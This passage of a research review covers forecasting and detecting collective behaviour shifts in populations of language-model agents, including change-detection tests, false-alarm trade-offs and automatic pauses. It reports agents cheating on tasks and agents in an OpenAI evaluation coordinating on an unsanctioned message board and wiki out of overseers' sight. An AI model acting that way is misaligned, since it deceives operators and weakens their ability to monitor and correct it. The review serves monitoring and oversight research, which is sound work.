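Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, residents could exchange messages, work in one of three factories, explore, give resources away, attack one another or invest in a new resident. Each resident started with about eight units of resources, had to consume about one a day, and disappeared if it ran out. The runs lasted 50 or 100 days, and residents remembered the previous three days.

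The researchers changed residents' values through the prompt. In one version, they told residents to reject benevolence, focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being. Communities in which every resident rejected benevolence collapsed quickly.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the share of such residents mattered by running separate communities in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents held a changed value. Average population sometimes changed sharply between two neighbouring shares. The main text puts this change at about 25% when residents reject benevolence and at about 75% when they are told to value power. The appendix mentions a change at about 50% for benevolence. The shares were 25 points apart and each had three runs, so the experiment can't locate a threshold precisely or distinguish a jump from a steep slope. It also compares different communities, so it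 does not show one community shifting as a value spreads through it.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated how large a loss a community could survive. They started communities with between three and 33 residents and measured the average change in population at each size. The average change was zero at two sizes. The larger is a stable equilibrium, and the smaller is an unstable one, below which the population tends to shrink towards collapse. The difference between the two sizes is roughly the number of residents a stable community could lose at once and still recover. If the two sizes merged, the stable equilibrium would disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

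In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues also report the lag-one autocorrelation of the population. The formula for fading disturbances converts it into a recovery time:

| Value that half of the residents rejected | Distance to the hilltop (residents) | Lag-one autocorrelation | Days for half of a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
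| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

Communities closer to the hilltop recovered more slowly, as the theory predicts. But the recovery times are long compared with runs of 50 or 100 days, so slow growth or decline after the start probably accounts for some of the autocorrelation. Both measures also come from the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate experiments.

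More importantly, the autocorrelations come only from communities that did not collapse. They can be used to compare conditions, but they do not forecast when a community will collapse. A forecasting test would calculate the autocorrelation day by day in every community, then check whether it rose earlier or further in those that later collapsed. Proverbio and colleagues did this for the bees, and the indicators failed that test.

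The distance to the hilltop is the more useful result because it predicts how a community would respond to a push. Removing ten residents at once should tip most communities that lack benevolence into decline, while most unaltered ones should recover. Zhang and colleagues did not test this prediction. They caution that the thresholds depend on the underlying model, although a Mistral model gave similar broad patterns.

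### Predicting a group from its first opinions

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, comes closer to a forecast. It ran about 10,000 communities, most with 32 language-model agents that discussed one question for eight rounds. The questions were mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to accept or reject. Each agent had its own expertise or personality and received messages from agents labelled friendly or unfriendly.

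The researchers fitted a version of the logit rule to the agents' changes of opinion. An agent's chance of choosing one answer depended on its own leaning and on its contacts' current answers, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues then gave this rule only the initial opinions and let it predict every later round. They compared it with three simpler forecasts:

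- Persistence assumes that every agent keeps its initial opinion.
- The interaction-free forecast uses only the agent's personality or expertise and the question.
- The mean-field forecast adds a pull towards the group's average opinion but ignores who is in contact with whom.

Opinions rarely change from one round to the next, so always predicting no change would score well on a simple count of correct predictions. El and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to two groups, the agents that changed their answer and the agents that kept it, so guessing scores 50.

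The rule scored between 75 and 86 when it was given the current round and predicted the next, and between 61 and 77 when it was given only the initial opinions and predicted all eight rounds. In the eight-round forecasts, using the network gave the rule a lead over the best of the three simpler forecasts that ranged from 0.1 points, for a Gemma model on mathematics, to 13 points, for GPT-4o-mini on political statements.

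A group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave similar scores, so the method is not limited to small groups of older models.

Forecasts for whole groups worked only in aggregate. The rule reproduced the share of groups that kept their majority, lost it, reversed it or stayed divided, with an average error of about three percentage points per outcome for mathematics and five for politics. Neither the rule nor any other method based only on the starting conditions could reliably predict a particular group's outcome, because identical groups often ended differently when El and colleagues ran them again. The forecast for a single group is therefore a probability, as it is for chance escapes.

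The fitted rule also explains why undecided groups did not stay undecided. A magnet loses its overall direction above a critical temperature, where random motion overcomes the pull between neighbouring atoms. El and colleagues varied the amount of randomness in their rule and found a similar critical level for the communities. The real agents were below that level, so the undecided state was unstable and groups tended to form firm opinions. The rule therefore predicts that an undecided group will become decided, but not in which round.

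Eight rounds are too few to test forecasts of long plateaus. A next step would be to run the fitted rule for thousands of rounds, count how often a settled majority reverses, and compare that rate with the rate among real agents over the same number of rounds. The rule might fail this test, because rare responses that hardly matter in eight rounds can determine how long a plateau lasts. The agents also saw only the latest messages, so their later opinions depended on little besides their current ones. This may not be true of agents that keep notes or long conversation histories.

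### Running copies of the group

Operators of software agents can copy the whole group and run the copies ahead of the original. If ten of 100 copies shift within 1,000 rounds, the original's chance of shifting in that period is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. This works for any cause within the group, as long as the copies include everything the agents remember. If the copies' shifts cluster around a particular round, the original may shift around then too.

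An operator could also give 100 copies of the group the same small disturbance and average their return to normal, which would measure p directly without a long record. In other copies, the operator could plant increasing numbers of committed agents to find the group's current critical mass. If it takes ten agents to shift the group in January and four in March, the group has become easier to overturn, even if its ordinary behaviour has not changed.

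Rare shifts are still hard to forecast. If none of 100 copies shifts, the chance of a shift could still be as high as 3%. Running the copies can also take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used about 1.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for 312 runs, so 100 copies of such a community would need over 400 million. Testing copies also won't show the effect of an outside push, such as next month's model update, unless the operator thinks to include it in the test.

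## Detecting a shift once it has begun

A monitor can be useful without forecasting shifts, as long as it detects one while few agents have switched and there is still time to stop the rest from following.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the agents in a group cheat on 2% of their tasks, and a shift would raise the rate to 10%. One case of cheating is weak evidence of a shift, because it happens on average once in every 50 tasks even when nothing has changed, but several cases close together are stronger evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total of this evidence.

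Each task changes the total by the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observed result at the new rate, divided by its probability at the old rate. Cheating is five times as likely at 10% as at 2%, so each case adds ln 5, or about 1.61. Honest work is slightly less likely at the new rate (90% against 98%), so each honest task subtracts about 0.085. The total cannot fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + change).

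Without this floor, a long honest period would leave a large negative total, which a real shift would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

At the old rate, the total tends to fall by 0.051 per task, so it is usually close to zero. At the new rate, it tends to rise by 0.084 per task, so an alarm set at 6.9 sounds after roughly 80 tasks on average. About eight of those tasks involve cheating, compared with one or two at the old rate.

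The alarm level also determines how often false alarms occur. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a review of the field, gives a guarantee that false alarms are at least e^b observations apart on average when the alarm level is b. At a level of 6.9, that is about 1,000 tasks. A fuller calculation for this example gives about 34,000, so the guarantee is conservative. Raising the alarm level by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only about 27 tasks to the delay. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about ten times as many tasks as detecting a rise from 2% to 10%, even with a test designed for 4%.

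### Pooling the agents or watching each one

A monitor can run one test on everyone's tasks or a separate test for each agent. Suppose that 100 independent agents each do one task a round, and that the operator accepts at most one false alarm per 1,000 rounds on average. Both designs then need an alarm level of about 11.5, but their average delays are very different:

| | One agent starts cheating 10% of the time | All 100 do |
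|---|---|---|
| Separate test for each agent | 135 rounds | 30 rounds |
| One test on all tasks | 7,000 rounds | Under 2 rounds |

(Each pooled test looks for the right group average, which is 2.08% in the first column and 10% in the second.)

One changed agent hardly moves the average of 100, so testing each agent separately works better at the very start of a shift. Testing the pooled data works far better once many agents have changed. Halme and Koivunen similarly found that the best method depended on how many data streams had changed when they simulated changes in 1, 25, 50 or all of 100. An operator who doesn't know how a shift will begin can run both kinds of test with slightly higher alarm thresholds.

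Correlated agents provide less information than the same number of independent agents. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model. At that correlation, 100 agents provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, so the pooled test would need about 90 rounds instead of two to gather the same evidence.

Correlation also causes false alarms if the test ignores it. When a badly worded task leads 12 of the 100 agents to cheat in the same round, the total rises by almost 12 and the alarm sounds, because the test counts one event as 12 separate pieces of evidence.

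### Why most alarms can be false

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real shifts are rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 groups every week, and one of them really shifts each week. The test detects 80% of real shifts and has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm for each unchanged group. The 999 unchanged groups then produce about ten false alarms a week, while the real shift produces 0.8 alarms on average. About one alarm in 13 or 14 is real, even though any single unchanged group gives a false alarm only about once in two years.

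For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.08%. A second check on fresh data can do better. If it has the same error rates as the first, about 0.1 false alarms and 0.64 real ones pass both checks each week, so about six in seven are real. This works only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, and a badly worded task that is still in use would make both fail.

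The false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is about 93% in this example. Halme and Koivunen describe a way to control it when analysts know how often shifts begin and what the data look like before and after. If each group's alarm sounds only when the probability that a shift has begun there reaches 90%, at most 10% of alarms will be false on average. When analysts lack this information about shifts and data, some methods can still keep the rate low by raising the alarm threshold over time, but they take longest to detect shifts that begin late, which is a serious drawback for groups with long plateaus.

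### What to measure

Average behaviour is easiest to record, but hidden changes such as neutral drift can go on for a long time without affecting it.

The correlation between agents can rise before their average choice changes. If 100 independent agents each choose A half of the time, the share choosing A typically varies by about 5 percentage points from round to round. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, it varies by about 17 points, though the average is still 50%. The 2025 paper *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* adapts the cumulative-sum test to detect this kind of change in joint structure. However, estimating a correlation takes many rounds, and a shared task or data feed can also raise it.

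Records of who communicates with whom are most informative when the normal pattern is simple. The roughly 1,200 agents that METR found on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board were meant to be isolated from one another, so even one message between them was strong evidence that something had changed. On a platform where agents exchange messages all day, a monitor has to look for changes in the pattern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests tracking the share of interactions between AI systems, whether clusters form, and whether any agents become very central. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds sudden changes in message volume, which may mean that agents are triggering one another in a loop. Neither work tests its advice on a real population.

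An agent's internal quantities can change before its behaviour does. The two Q-learners' value estimates for the neglected action were rising slowly long before their cooperation collapsed. The measures that Rudd-Jones and colleagues calculated from the parameters of simulated learners are not guaranteed to predict later behaviour in neural networks. Reasoning traces, tool calls and changes to stored memories may be more practical to monitor in language-model agents, but outside observers seldom have access to them.

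### Learners that watch one another

Learning agents have their own reason to detect a change in a partner's policy: a good reply to the old policy may be a bad reply to the new one. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), an agent estimated how cooperative its opponent was and matched its own behaviour to that estimate. It earned more than it would have by always cooperating, even when the opponent changed policy partway through. But it needed several episodes to recognise each change, so its accuracy fell when the opponent changed quickly, and the opponent could change again before the agent had adjusted.

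Some detectors look for a change in the agent's own rewards, which works poorly when rewards are irregular. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), the agent instead predicts what its opponent will do and keeps a running measure of its errors. If the errors grow, the opponent has probably changed its policy. This can reveal a change before the agent's rewards fall. The experiments used simulated environments, and detecting one opponent's change is simpler than detecting a shift that spreads through a group.

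### Trials of group monitoring

Proposals for monitoring whole groups are more common than trials. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends that operators watch for correlated behaviour and release model updates gradually. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analytical framework prepared for the Australian government, considers who could do the monitoring. An organisation can observe all the agents it runs, and the operator of a platform shared by several organisations can monitor the network of interactions there. Nobody can monitor the whole network on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues regard detection across whole populations there as an unsolved problem.

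Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a method for detecting changes in agents when an observer can only ask them questions. They built 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a language model with access to one politician's real tweets up to a given date. They asked each agent the same questions at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, 25 times per question, and converted the answers into positions on a map where similar agents lie close together. To decide whether an agent had moved between two dates, they compared its movement with the movement that appeared when they randomly shuffled its answers between those dates.

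Answers about public health changed most around the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers about general politics showed a weaker pattern, and answers about sweets showed none. This is good evidence that the method responds to a real change in the agents' information. However, the test did not involve a real population of interacting agents, and the change came from a shared outside cause, the pandemic. In simulations, the method also reported a change in 5–10% of cases where nothing had changed. At that rate, an operator who checked 1,000 unchanged agents a week would get 50 to 100 false alarms.

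A monitor also needs a definition of normal behaviour, which is hard to set when agents are supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) had five language-model agents question one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time. They reduced the group's answers to one number per step and raised an alarm when it left its usual range. With a range fixed early in the run, the alarm sounded repeatedly because the agents kept learning. Recalculating the range from the previous 200 steps removed most of these false alarms, but slow drift then tended to stay within the range.

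Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces some version of this trade-off. Collective shifts are fast compared with the plateaus before them, so a moving range should work better for them than for a gradual decline. The experiment was a simulation, and the larger versions, with up to 100,000 agents, used a simple formula instead of the language model. The researchers also calculated the group's position from the complete record, including later steps, so a live monitor would need a modified method.

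A detector developed on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum rule on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3. A simpler rule caught 11 with Llama 3 and 16 with Gemma 3, but it also flagged 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama 3 and 3 of 12 with Gemma 3. These were single conversations, not groups of agents, but an operator whose agents run on several models would face the same problem.

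Detecting a shift is difficult partly because the classic tests require the distribution of the data before a change, and nobody can write that down for free text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) measures the evidence for a change by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that new data will differ from the old. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so large winnings are unlikely without a real change. The method monitors the inputs and outputs of AI systems and was not designed specifically for groups of agents.

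Two studies measured real populations. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) repeatedly sampled up to 750 posts from Moltbook during April and May 2026, and followed some measures until August. The distribution of the agents' use of common words differed between April and May, and successive samples resembled each other more than samples in shuffled order did. Much of the similarity in content faded within hours, and there was no strong weekly cycle. Several other apparent patterns disappeared when Kopteva compared them with suitable controls, so someone watching the raw measures could have reported shifts that never happened. The study fixed its measurements in advance, as a working monitor must, but it had no known collective shift on which to test an alarm.

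*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) analyses the archive of a public wiki that agents in an OpenAI evaluation used to coordinate between May and July 2026. The archive contains 14,591 page revisions, and the wiki's operator also published its log of page requests. The agents settled on common report formats within a day, and a statistical test dated the start of coordination to within 15 minutes. Dating a shift afterwards is easier than detecting it live, because analysts can also use the data that came after it.

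Even with these records, Lütje could not establish why the formats spread. Among newcomers whose first page did not use the agents' shared marker, 40% of those that later adopted it had already requested other pages containing it, compared with 32% of those that never adopted it. Lütje first took this difference as evidence of copying but withdrew that interpretation, because agents inclined to use the marker may also have chosen different pages to read. The request log did not record whether an agent received a page or acted on it.

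### Test populations that run ahead

An operator can also start a test population some weeks before the main one and watch it for shifts. If a shift depends on accumulated experience, the test population should reach it first. If the cause is an outside event, such as a change in a shared data source, both populations will shift on the same date and the test will give no warning.

Small test populations can mislead because they may not include the agent that starts a shift. If one agent in 1,000 would cheat without seeing anyone else do so, a test with 20 agents has only a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment with 10,000 agents will have about ten. Small tests can also overstate the risk of a shift, since chance upsets a small group's convention more easily than a large one's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that some behaviour appears only at the scale and variety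 of real use, so testing beforehand is not enough.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes larger tests practical by having each model write its strategy as a program. Developers can read the programs, run hundreds of them together and reject dangerous ones before release. The framework also simulates users who switch to whichever models and instructions earn the most, which shows where a population might end up. But each program is fixed once written, so these tests will miss shifts that arise because agents change their strategies with experience.

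*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests training smaller models to stand in for expensive ones. This allows larger populations, but the smaller models have to respond to one another as the originals would. A smaller model can match the original's answers to isolated questions and still react slightly differently to other agents, and such small differences can determine whether a behaviour spreads.

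### When the shift is faster than the response

A spreading behaviour continues to spread while the evidence builds up. Suppose that cheating has been steady at 2% and then starts to grow with an advantage of 0.05 per step, as in the earlier example of steady growth. For the cumulative-sum test with its alarm at 6.9, the average course is:

| Independent tasks observed per step | Share cheating when the alarm sounds | Steps left until 90% cheat |
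|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60 |
| 10 | 11% | 86 |
| 100 | 7% | 97 |

Observing 100 times as many tasks triggers the alarm only 37 steps earlier. Even the slowest alarm leaves two months to respond if a step is a day, but the fastest leaves only about a minute and a half if a step is a second. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI planned to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. That would be soon enough if steps take a day but far too late if they take a second.

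Fast detection also helps little if people misjudge the alarm. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 11 days before the rush of agents to the message board on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe, but recognising one known incident afterwards does not show how many false alarms they would raise among ordinary agents.

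When a shift finishes before anyone can read an alert, the response has to be automatic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes forced pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses a set limit. The five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash was one such pause. An alarm that comes too late to stop the shift can still limit the damage, for example by prompting the operator to undo recent actions or restore the agents from a saved state.

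False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, because nobody checks the alarm before the system acts on it. In the example of 1,000 groups, the operator would pause 13 or 14 groups for every real shift caught. Pausing automatically is worthwhile only if catching a shift prevents more than about 14 times the harm that one pause causes. A trading halt of a few seconds could easily meet that condition, but a day-long stop to a hospital's scheduling agents might not.
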